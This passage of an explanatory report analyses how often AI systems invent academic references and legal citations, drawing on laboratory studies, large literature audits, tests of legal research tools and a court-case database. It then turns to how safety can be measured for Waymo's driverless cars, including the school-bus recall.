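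GPT-5-mini also gave far fewer references than most of the other models. Llama 4 Scout's hallucination rate was about four times as high, but it produced eleven times as many hallucinated references from the same prompts. It also produced more real ones, 4,531 against 3,149. So part of GPT-5-mini's advantage may come from stopping when it runs out of real works it can cite, which is a form of abstention.

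All ten models invented more references when the prompt asked for recent work than when it asked for classic work, as expected if they reproduce the most-cited papers most accurately. When at least three models cited the same work, it was real 95.6% of the time, presumably because different models seldom make up the same title.

### Checking 111 million references

Laboratory tests can't show how many invented references end up in print, because authors may remove them first. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) covers 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, dated from January 2020 to August 2025. Three of its four sources are archives of preprints, which are papers posted before journal review. The fourth is a random tenth of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

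They checked titles only, and left out references that gave none. The check had three steps.

1. A program searched for each title in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It accepted small differences, such as up to three changed characters. This matched 95.1% of the references.
2. GPT-4o-mini sorted the rest. It discarded references to things like news articles, which the databases don't cover, and picked out the title again where the program had misread it. A second search left 1.54% unmatched.
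3. The researchers looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. They accepted a title if the work itself was there or if at least three other papers had cited it.

Many of the references still unmatched after these steps are real, but the works appear in no database or their titles are garbled or translated. Before people began using ChatGPT in late 2022, such references made up a fairly steady share of the total. Zhao and colleagues therefore treated the November 2022 share as the normal level of error and counted only the excess as hallucinated.

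Suppose 40 in every 10,000 references were unmatched in November 2022 and 79 in August 2025. The estimated hallucination rate would be the difference, 39 in 10,000, or 0.39%. This estimate doesn't require identifying which 39 of the 79 were invented. The researchers also adjusted for where the cited works had appeared, so that a shift towards poorly indexed journals would not be mistaken for a rise in invented references.

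| | Papers checked | Hallucinated references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computing) | 1,465,145 | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 261,928 | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law) | 421,698 | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (medicine, biology) | 374,807 | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central number appears to be scaled up from the one-tenth sample to the whole archive.

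The method assumes that ordinary errors stayed at their 2022 level. They may have risen, because databases have had less time to index the newest papers, so real references to them may go unmatched more often. A manual check makes this unlikely to explain much of the rise. Eight students searched the internet, without AI tools, for 100 unmatched references from each archive, all from the third quarter of 2025. Zhao and colleagues report that the share the students judged non-existent matched the statistical estimate in all four archives, within the margin of sampling error.

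Other choices make the estimate too low. An invented title that three papers have already copied counts as real, and so does a real title with the wrong authors.

The study's best-known figure is 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The data stop in August, so the researchers fitted an exponential curve to the monthly numbers to project the last four months. The four August figures add up to 12,738. Four more months at that level, with no further growth, would add about 51,000, so more than a third of the annual total is probably projection. "Conservative" fairly describes how the researchers matched titles, but it is a less apt description of a forecast that assumes continued exponential growth.

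### What moderators and reviewers missed

Few papers had a reference list that was mostly fake. The growth in invented references was mainly in papers where up to a tenth of the references were unmatched. A reviewer who checked two or three references in such a paper would probably find nothing wrong.

Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 papers that arXiv had rejected. By August 2025, 2.2% of the references in rejected papers were invented, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators weren't systematically checking references, but they were rejecting papers that also had other faults. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the invented references passed moderation.

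The researchers compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references with the versions later published in journals. An estimated 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained, so authors, reviewers and editors together removed only about one in seven. The comparison covers only papers that a journal accepted, so it misses any invented references that peer review stopped by rejecting the whole paper.

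Good journals also published invented references. Hallucination rates were lowest in the top tenth of journals by scientific impact and highest in the bottom tenth, with no clear trend in between. Invented references also appeared in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference whose authors presumably know more about the problem than most researchers. Fortune (2026) reports that ICLR, another AI conference, has hired a company to check future submissions for invented references.

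### Counts from 2026

A second audit, which continues into early 2026, appears in *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin, Gupta and two colleagues (2026). They examined nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central and defined a fabricated reference as one whose title matches no existing publication. According to the news site The Decoder, they flagged 4,046 of the 97.1 million references they checked as fabricated, across 2,810 papers.

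About one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). The rise therefore continued after Zhao and colleagues' data ended.

The two audits produced very different rates of invented references. Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central implies roughly one invented reference for every seven or eight papers in August 2025. Topaz and colleagues found 56.9 per 10,000 papers in early 2026, or one for every 176, which is less than a twentieth of the rate from Zhao and colleagues.

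Much of the gap probably arises because the *Lancet* audit excluded references without a PubMed identifier, the number PubMed assigns to each article. Practical Neurology lists this among the audit's limitations. An invented article has no number of its own, so the rule probably removed many of the references the audit was meant to find. The researchers also measured how many of the references they flagged were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they missed. The *Lancet* figures are therefore better evidence that the rate is rising than of how high it is.

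Language models are very likely the main cause of the rise. In Zhao and colleagues' data, it came after ChatGPT's release and was largest in the fields and papers that showed the most signs of AI-assisted writing. Neither audit can prove that language models caused it, because dishonest authors and companies that sell fake papers also invent references.

### How both results can be true

The laboratory and field rates have different denominators. Walters and Wilder divided by the references that a model wrote. Zhao and colleagues divided by all the references in published papers, most of which people presumably found for themselves. A simple formula connects the two:

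field rate = u × h × m,

where u is the share of published references that came from a language model before anyone removed the invented ones, h is the share of those that the model invented, and m is the share of the invented ones that the authors failed to remove. (The formula ignores the small change in the total when authors delete references.)

Suppose that models supply 4% of references and invent 20% of those, and that authors miss half of the invented ones. The field rate is then 0.4%. Now suppose that models improve and invent only 2%, but they supply 25% of all references and authors miss 80% of the invented ones. The field rate is still 0.4%, even though models invent references a tenth as often. These numbers are made up, but they show why a rising field rate is poor evidence that models aren't improving, and why better models don't guarantee a cleaner literature.

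The dates also differ, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told 林 (2026) in *AI催生生物医学科研危机* that a biomedical paper usually takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. By that estimate, the papers published in early 2026 were submitted between about June and November 2025. The newest models that Queen and Zou tested are from September 2026, so papers written with them will mostly reach journals in 2027. The field rate may already have begun to fall among papers now being written, but neither audit could have detected it.

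Published laboratory studies are often out of date too. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) covers 1,845 publications that compared language models, and the median tested model was 474 days old when the results appeared. A hallucination rate for "ChatGPT" in a recent journal may therefore describe a model that few people still use.

It is less clear how many authors still use older or cheaper models. Most of the AI traffic through Vercel, which provides tools for web developers, goes to models less than two months old (Cawley, 2026, *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release*). But software developers change models quickly and often pay for the best ones. A doctoral student with a free chatbot may be using a model closer to those in Naser's audit.

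Search tools could raise or lower the field rate. A model that looks up papers may invent fewer of them. The librarian Tay writes in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* that invented references are no longer a serious issue at Tay's institution. However, Google Scholar creates an entry for a cited work even when it can't find the work, so an invented reference in one paper can turn up in a search and look real to the next author or their chatbot. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries are becoming more common.

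They also suggest that search tools and research assistants caused the sharp rise in mid-2024 by making it easy to add references automatically. Topaz attributes the timing to the delay between writing and publication. That delay can't fully explain it, because preprints appear soon after submission, and the preprint archives show the steep rise at about the same time.

Finally, authors may not check their references, or may check them badly. Topaz, who studies AI in medicine, told 林 about using a chatbot to polish a commentary and then checking the references through several rounds of revision. A journal editor still found a reference that did not exist.

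Better data could separate these explanations.

| Possible cause | Data that would test it |
|---|---|
| Papers in the counts were written with older models | Field rates by date of writing, continued through 2027. They should fall as papers written with newer models appear. |
| Authors use cheap or free models | Which model each author used, and whether it could search |
| More authors take references from models | The share of papers with any references from a model, year by year |
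| Each author takes more references from models | The number of such references per paper |
| Search tools return invented works | Whether an invented title was already in Google Scholar when the author cited it |
| Authors don't check | The references in a chatbot's reply compared with those in the submitted paper |

Disclosures in published papers could provide some of this information, but authors who don't check their references may not describe their AI use accurately either. An experiment would be more reliable. Researchers could give authors the same writing task with different models, with and without search, and count the invented references in the models' replies and in the finished papers.

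Until such data exist, the fairest reading is that both results are right. Some recent models rarely invent references when asked for a short review. But readers of the biomedical literature were more likely to come across an invented reference in early 2026 than in any earlier year of the audit. When Topaz and colleagues checked, 98.4% of the papers with invented references had been neither corrected nor retracted.

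### Real papers that don't support the claim

Topaz and colleagues point out that a reference implies both that the source exists and that it supports the claim. All the rates above, except Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli's, mainly measure whether the source exists, but a model that cites only real papers can still mislead readers about their contents.

In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written about using poetry to discuss environmental change with underserved communities. Claude replied that the paper had proved poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper, a study of poetry workshops, did not measure memory and does not contain that figure. Illingworth points out in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (2026) that only someone who had read the paper could have spotted the error from the summary. The poetry paper's title would have passed every step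 of Zhao and colleagues' check.

There is less evidence on how often this happens. *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots* (Aljamaan and Malki, 2024) examined 500 references from medical chatbots. The title was wrong in 33.8% of them, while 61.6% were not relevant to the question. Relevance is only a rough substitute for support, because a reference can be on the right topic and still fail to support a claim. Those chatbots are also now old. In HalluHard, the test that checks claims against their cited sources, even Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Yesil Science's *AI models fail at medical citations* (September 2026) still described the most advanced models as frequently citing the wrong medical papers.

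A fix for invented references may not reduce the number of real references that don't support the claim, and may even increase it. Suppose a model gives 100 references, of which 20 are invented, 20 are real but don't support the claim, and 60 are real and do support it. Its developer adds a step that looks up every title and replaces any invented ones with the closest real paper. If 5 of the 20 replacements happen to support the claim, the model now gives no invented references, 35 that don't support the claim, and 65 that do. The developer can truthfully announce that invented references have fallen from 20% to zero, but the share that readers can rely on has risen only from 60% to 65%.

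Zhao and colleagues expect automatic checkers to reduce invented references substantially if publishers adopt them, since a program only has to look up a title. Misused references are harder to find because someone has to read the source and judge whether it supports the claim, which is also what makes summaries difficult to grade. A count of misused references in published papers would also need a baseline from before 2022, because researchers misquoted one another's papers long before they used chatbots.

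## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Language models invent court cases as well as academic references. In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a court filing they had researched with ChatGPT. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of such incidents, records that the filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the other side questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also made up.

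Companies that sell legal research software offered their products as a safer alternative, and some said they had solved hallucination. Casetext promised in 2023 that its assistant, CoCounsel, "does not make up facts". LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". In February 2024 Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, said that its method "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Thomson Reuters owns both Westlaw and Casetext. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) found that the companies had given no clear evidence for these claims, so it tested three of the products.

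### Fetching documents first

All three products use retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. When a user asks a question, a search program picks out relevant documents, such as court decisions and statutes, from a database. The software adds text from these documents to the prompt, and the language model uses it to write an answer. If someone asks when the Supreme Court decided *Brown v. Board of Education*, the search program finds the case and gives the model the date, so the model doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

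Retrieval makes answering a question more like summarising a supplied document. The model is less likely to invent a case, but the search program can fetch the wrong documents, and the model can misread the right ones.

Legal search is especially difficult because a document can use the right words and still be irrelevant. It may come from another state, or a higher court may have overruled it. Magesh and colleagues asked Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a death in a plane crash. The search returned material on dismissing bankruptcy and patent cases, although the question was about negligence.

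Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research cited a passage that did not support its answer about a case involving the online game Second Life. According to the answer, the court had recognised players' intellectual property rights in what they created. In the cited passage, the court was only describing an announcement by the company that ran the game.

### The Stanford test

Magesh and colleagues, mostly at Stanford University, wrote or collected 202 questions. They registered the questions publicly before the test, so they couldn't later drop the ones the tools answered well. Eighty were general research questions, including some from practice papers for the US bar exam. Another 70 were about law that had changed or that differed between courts, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 rested on a false premise. One asked for a case showing that a pedestrian can be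 charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would otherwise have reached someone's solar panels.

The researchers graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support its claims. They counted refusals as incomplete, along with correct answers that lacked citations. The last column of the table is calculated from the others and leaves out the incomplete answers.

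| | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without retrieval, so retrieval probably helped. But Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's 17% hallucination rate only because it left so many questions without a full answer.

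These rates are approximate. With a sample of 202 questions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 12% to 22% for Lexis+ AI and from about 27% to 40% for Westlaw. Another grader independently marked 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 85% of them.

Some of the gap in error rates between Lexis+ AI and Westlaw comes from the length of their answers. Lexis+ AI's answers averaged 219 words, and Westlaw's averaged 350. If every word were equally likely to introduce an error, and a 219-word answer had a 17% chance of containing one, a 350-word answer would have a 26% chance. Length could therefore account for about half of the gap.

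The two tools also tended to fail at different stages. Poor searching contributed to 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinated answers but only 20% of Westlaw's. Errors in reasoning contributed to 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A better language model would probably have helped Westlaw more than Lexis+ AI, because Westlaw's search had often found useful documents.

### A real case that held the opposite

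One of Westlaw's answers cited *Robers v. United States*, a 2014 Supreme Court decision about how much a person convicted of loan fraud must repay. The law reduces that amount by the value of any property the bank has got back. According to the answer, the Court had established that a bank gets back part of the loan money when it receives the collateral, such as a house, that secured the loan. The Court had decided the opposite, because the property the bank lost was the money it lent, and receiving a house does not return that money.

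Suppose a fraudster borrows $200,000, and the bank takes over a house worth $150,000 but sells it for only $120,000. Under the rule in Westlaw's answer, the fraudster would still owe $50,000. Under the actual decision, only the money from the sale counts, so the fraudster owes $80,000.

The case exists, the Supreme Court decided it, and it deals with this question. As with a misused academic reference, only someone who read the case would find the error.

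### What the vendors replied

Thomson Reuters at first objected, fairly, that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The original May 2024 study covered Ask Practical Law AI, which searches the company's guides and articles for lawyers but not court decisions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that Dahn's "nearly zero" had referred to the Westlaw product. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to it. The company then granted access, and the Westlaw product hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, which made the company's claim look worse.

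Thomson Reuters then objected to the questions. Dahn wrote that some were of types the company rarely or never saw from customers, and that its own tests, on hundreds of realistic questions, had found Westlaw's tool about 90% accurate. Only the companies know what their customers ask, and Magesh and colleagues concede in their paper that they weren't estimating how often lawyers meet hallucinations in practice. They chose difficult questions because those most need research, and because they wanted to know whether retrieval had solved the problem.

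Dahn's 90% may therefore be a better guide to everyday use than the Stanford figures, although outsiders can't check it. But it still means that about one answer in ten is inaccurate, which is far from zero. His claim makes more sense if "hallucinations" meant only invented cases and statutes, the examples he gave in the interview.

LexisNexis defended its promise by stressing the word "linked". In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company wrote that "our promise to you is not perfection", only that linked citations are free of hallucination. One of its executives told LawNext that a citation appears without a link when the company can't validate it against its own database. If so, the promise is true almost by definition, because a linked case must be in the database and so can't be an invented one. If the model does invent a case, the citation has no link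 and the promise doesn't cover it.

Many buyers would take "hallucination-free" to mean much more than that the cited cases exist. Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case decided by a different judge, probably because the plaintiff was called Luther. They point out that a tool could also meet the narrow definition by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question. So would a tool that wrote briefs without inventing any cases, as the bet between Marcus and Brundage requires, but misdescribed every case it cited.

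By August 2024 Thomson Reuters was making a more modest claim. In *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, Dahn (2024) preferred the word "errors" because people often use "hallucination" only for fabrication. Dahn expected it to be "quite some time" before answers were free of errors, and wrote that lawyers would need to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors. This is a sensible rule for court filings, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

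Dahn and the Stanford researchers still disagree about how much harm a bad citation does. Dahn considers the risk low when a correct answer has a wrong reference, because a lawyer who reads the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider real but misused cases potentially more dangerous than invented ones, because they are harder to spot. Dahn is right about lawyers who read every source, though they would also catch invented cases. The researchers are right about lawyers who only check that a case exists. Reading every source also uses some of the time the tools are supposed to save.

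### Tests since 2024

The Stanford figures describe products from the spring of 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version that April, just after the researchers had tested the old one. But people still cite the figures. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives 17% to 33% as the rate at which retrieval systems hallucinate. It also points to *United States v. Farris*, a 2026 federal appeals court decision. The decision is evidence that such errors still happen, but it doesn't show how often.

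The benchmarking company Vals AI ran a newer independent test. Its *VLAIR* (2025), published in October, put 200 questions about American law to ChatGPT and three specialised products: Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. Law firms supplied the questions and reference answers. Lawyers answered the same questions without generative AI, and at least two lawyers or law librarians graded each response without knowing its source.

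ChatGPT, which could search the web, scored 80% for accuracy, and the specialised products scored between 78% and 81%. The specialised products averaged six points more than ChatGPT for the quality of their sources. On the overall score, which combines accuracy, sources and presentation, the four AI products got between 74% and 78% and the lawyers got 69%. The lawyers may have lost marks for writing shorter answers that left out some of what the law firms expected.

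Answers could lose marks for being incomplete, so an accuracy of 80% doesn't mean that 20% of answers were hallucinated. The test therefore can't show whether hallucination has fallen since the Stanford study. But it does compare AI tools with people, which the Stanford study didn't. For a firm choosing between an AI tool and a junior lawyer, which one makes fewer serious mistakes matters more than whether the tool makes none.

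The products at the centre of the dispute are missing from these results. According to Briefly's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers*, Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and a third large company, vLex, agreed to take part but then withdrew. Vals AI tests products only with the vendor's consent and lets vendors withdraw before publication, so its published scores may be better than legal tools would get in general. At least one participant is also a Vals AI customer. The answers date from July 2025, and much stronger models have come out since.

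Repeating the Stanford test on current products would be more informative. The researchers kept a random half of their questions private to guard against contamination in later tests, according to the journal version of their paper (2025).

### Counting invented cases in court

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started his database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually a fake citation. It leaves out mere allegations, except for a few that Charlotin includes at his discretion.

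| Date | Cases listed | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 206 | MPR News (2025) |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 | Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* |

The total can only grow, but the number of new cases seems to be falling. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 so far for the fourth. At its current pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200.

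Some of this fall will probably disappear as Charlotin finds more cases from recent quarters. The database's total rose by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, but it had only 117 cases for the whole fourth quarter. If the quarters refer to the dates of the decisions, at least 33 of the added cases were decided before October.

Even a complete list of decisions would not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people write with AI. An invented case reaches the database only if the writer fails to remove it, someone notices it, the court mentions it in a decision, and Charlotin finds that decision. How often each of these happens can change from year to year.

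Suppose that people write a million filings with AI in one year, and 1% of them contain an invented case. If 2% of those 10,000 filings end up in the database, it gains 200 cases. The next year, people write three million filings with AI, and only 0.2% contain an invented case. But judges and opposing lawyers have learned to look, so 10% of those 6,000 filings end up in the database, which gains 600. The count has tripled, although the error rate is a fifth of what it was. (All these numbers are invented.)

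The count could also fall without any improvement in the tools if judges stopped writing about incidents that no longer seemed remarkable. The count also depends on access to court records. About 68% of the cases listed in October were from the United States, and Charlotin told Robert that court information is easier to obtain there.

Use of AI is growing. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates, who are mostly students, said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If more people use AI and courts still find fewer invented cases, the rate per filing has probably fallen. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, but more careful checking by lawyers would also lower the count, so the count alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

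Charlotin thinks there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". In July 2025 he also suspected there were many more than he had found. Both could be true, since even several times 2,334 cases would be few compared with all the filings that courts around the world receive.

The database is also poor evidence about the products that Magesh and colleagues tested. Hicks reports that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. They are more likely to use a general chatbot than an expensive subscription meant for law firms. The court often doesn't know which tool the person used. Most of the listed errors are fake citations, which a judge can discover by looking up the case. A filing that misdescribed *Robers v. United States* would be much less likely to appear in the database.

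## Driverless cars and rare failures

The companies that run driverless cars know how many miles the cars drive, so a count of crashes can be turned into an error rate, which a count of invented court cases can't. It is still very hard to show that driverless cars kill people as rarely as human drivers do, because deaths are so rare. In the United States in 2013, crashes killed about 1.09 people for every 100 million miles driven.

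### 275 million miles without a death

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, calculated how many miles of test driving it would take to show that a driverless car is at least as safe as a human driver. Their simplest calculation is the zero-failure bound, with miles in place of answers. At the human rate of 0.0000000109 deaths per mile, the rule of three gives 3 / 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death.

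A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. When the report came out, Google's driverless car project, which later became Waymo, had 55 cars and had driven them about 1.3 million miles since 2009.

Many safe cars would fail this test. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers has only a 9% chance of getting through 275 million miles without a death, and one that is 80% safer has a 55% chance. A death during the test would therefore be poor evidence that the car is less safe than human drivers.

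Showing that a car is safer by a given amount takes far more driving. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would have about 3 deaths, and a car that is 20% safer would average 2.4. No count of deaths could tell these apart. Over 11.3 billion miles, the expected numbers are about 124 and 99. Chance typically moves a count of 99 by about 10 in either direction, so a gap of 25 is large enough to notice. The formula for the number of miles, n, is

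n = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − λ))²,

where h is the human death rate per mile and λ is the car's. The number 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. Because the gap between the two rates is squared, small improvements need enormous distances. An improvement of 5% would take 215 billion miles.

Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so they need fewer miles.

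| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| that the car is no worse than people, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| the car's own rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| that the car is 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

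Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test driving before the public used them. Waymo has since driven far more miles than any 2016 test fleet could have, but largely while carrying passengers, so most of the evidence came after the cars were in use.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The company says they were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). These figures imply about 185 injury crashes, compared with 1,026 for human drivers. With 185 crashes, chance could move the 82% by only about three points either way. The larger uncertainty is in the 1,026, because the number of crashes human drivers would have had can only be estimated.

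Researchers make such an estimate by adjusting the crash rate of human drivers to make it comparable to Waymo's. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* describes an earlier comparison that covered 7.1 million miles and corrected for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes. The last correction is needed because Waymo must report its crashes to the government, while human drivers may settle a minor crash between themselves.

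Nobody knows exactly how many human crashes go unreported. Kalra and Paddock give one estimate that would raise the human injury rate from 77 to 103 per 100 million miles. If Waymo's benchmark includes a correction of that size and the correction is entirely wrong, the true reduction would be 76% instead of 82%. The benchmark would have to be more than five times too high for the advantage to disappear.

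The choice of roads can matter more. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The national rate in Kalra and Paddock's table is only 1.9 per million, and Waymo's rate would be just 33% lower than that. The higher benchmark is probably fairer, since Waymo works in cities, where there are more things to hit. The two benchmarks may also be based on different definitions of a crash.

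Waymo calculated the 82% itself, so the independent IIHS study is valuable. But *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (Hughes, 2026) objects to the study on the grounds that data on driverless crashes are much harder to sort through than data on human ones. The advantage also varies by place, and Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin, Texas, as the exception.

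Insurance claims offer a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries than human drivers in the same areas. Compared with drivers of the newest cars, which have features such as automatic braking, the reductions were 86% and 90%. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re both took part in this study. Since the different methods all show large reductions, Waymo's cars very likely have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, although the exact percentage is uncertain.

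The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record of no deaths over that distance would barely show that Waymo matches them. A single death would raise the distance needed to show this from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The death counts include deaths that another driver caused, for example by speeding into a stationary Waymo. The national rate also covers motorcycles and country roads. If people driving ordinary cars on Waymo's streets have half that death rate, the distances needed double.

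Waymo also claims 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026). Its cars probably cause fewer deaths as well, but this assumes that their serious crashes are no more likely to be fatal than human drivers' crashes. That assumption could be wrong if driverless cars have an unusual fault that is rare but deadly.

### When old miles stop counting

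All these calculations treat the 271 million miles as the record of one unchanging driver. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Jones (2025) quotes the reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who points out that RAND's argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". But Waymo regularly changes its software and adds new cities and roads.

Waymo's cars drove nearly 4 million miles a week in the first half of 2026. If, hypothetically, a new version came out every ten weeks and only the miles since the last update counted, Waymo would never have more than about 40 million. Even with no deaths in that distance, the death rate could still be nearly seven times that of human drivers. Discarding all the old miles is too strict, because most updates leave most of the driving unchanged. But counting them all ignores the possibility that an update made something worse, as one did in August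 2025.

Waymo describes the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo's cars had driven 100 million miles by July 2025, and Waymo says the fault did not appear until the update.

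### Stopped school buses

When a US school bus stops with its red lights flashing, other drivers generally have to stop too, because children may be about to cross the road. On 22 September 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

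Waymo's engineers found the fault that month and updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. A week later, Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, emailed the company about 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented and asked whether it planned a recall (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo filed a recall on 10 December, covering 3,067 cars that already had the new software. It had linked 12 citations to the fault, all from before the update was complete, and knew of no collisions.

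By then there was evidence that the update had not stopped the incidents. The Austin district had a video from 1 December of a Waymo passing a bus that had been flashing its lights for nearly a minute, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The district also lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for a four-hour test, and reported two or three more violations afterwards. Education Week (2026) reports that the district's count had reached 23 by late January 2026.

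One of the later incidents had a different cause. On 12 January a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, adds that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop and that five others also passed the bus.

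The November update was meant to stop the software from driving on when it was trying to avoid blocking a bus, but it could not prevent a mistake by a remote worker. Waymo may have completely fixed the fault named in the recall, but a failure in another part of the service would put a child crossing the road in the same danger.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, into whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The inquiry is not a finding that the remedy failed, and the total number of incidents is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026) notes.

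Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that the problem continued, but the update may still have helped. The period after it was much longer, and the fleet was driving more. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the update and 30 in the 36 school weeks after it, when the cars were driving twice as far each week. The number of incidents per mile would have fallen by about four-fifths.

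The Austin count doesn't show whether Waymo's cars are worse than people at stopping for buses, either. The district has cameras on all 519 of its buses, and drivers illegally pass them a little over 7,000 times a year, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. Waymo's 23 incidents are about 0.7% of the roughly 3,500 that would occur in half a school year. Waymo's cars therefore did worse than the average driver only if they made up less than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had met a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed to settle this.

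Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging if true, but those months include the summer holidays, and a citation requires someone to record and report the violation. The cameras on Austin's buses make that likely, but other districts may not have cameras on every bus.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

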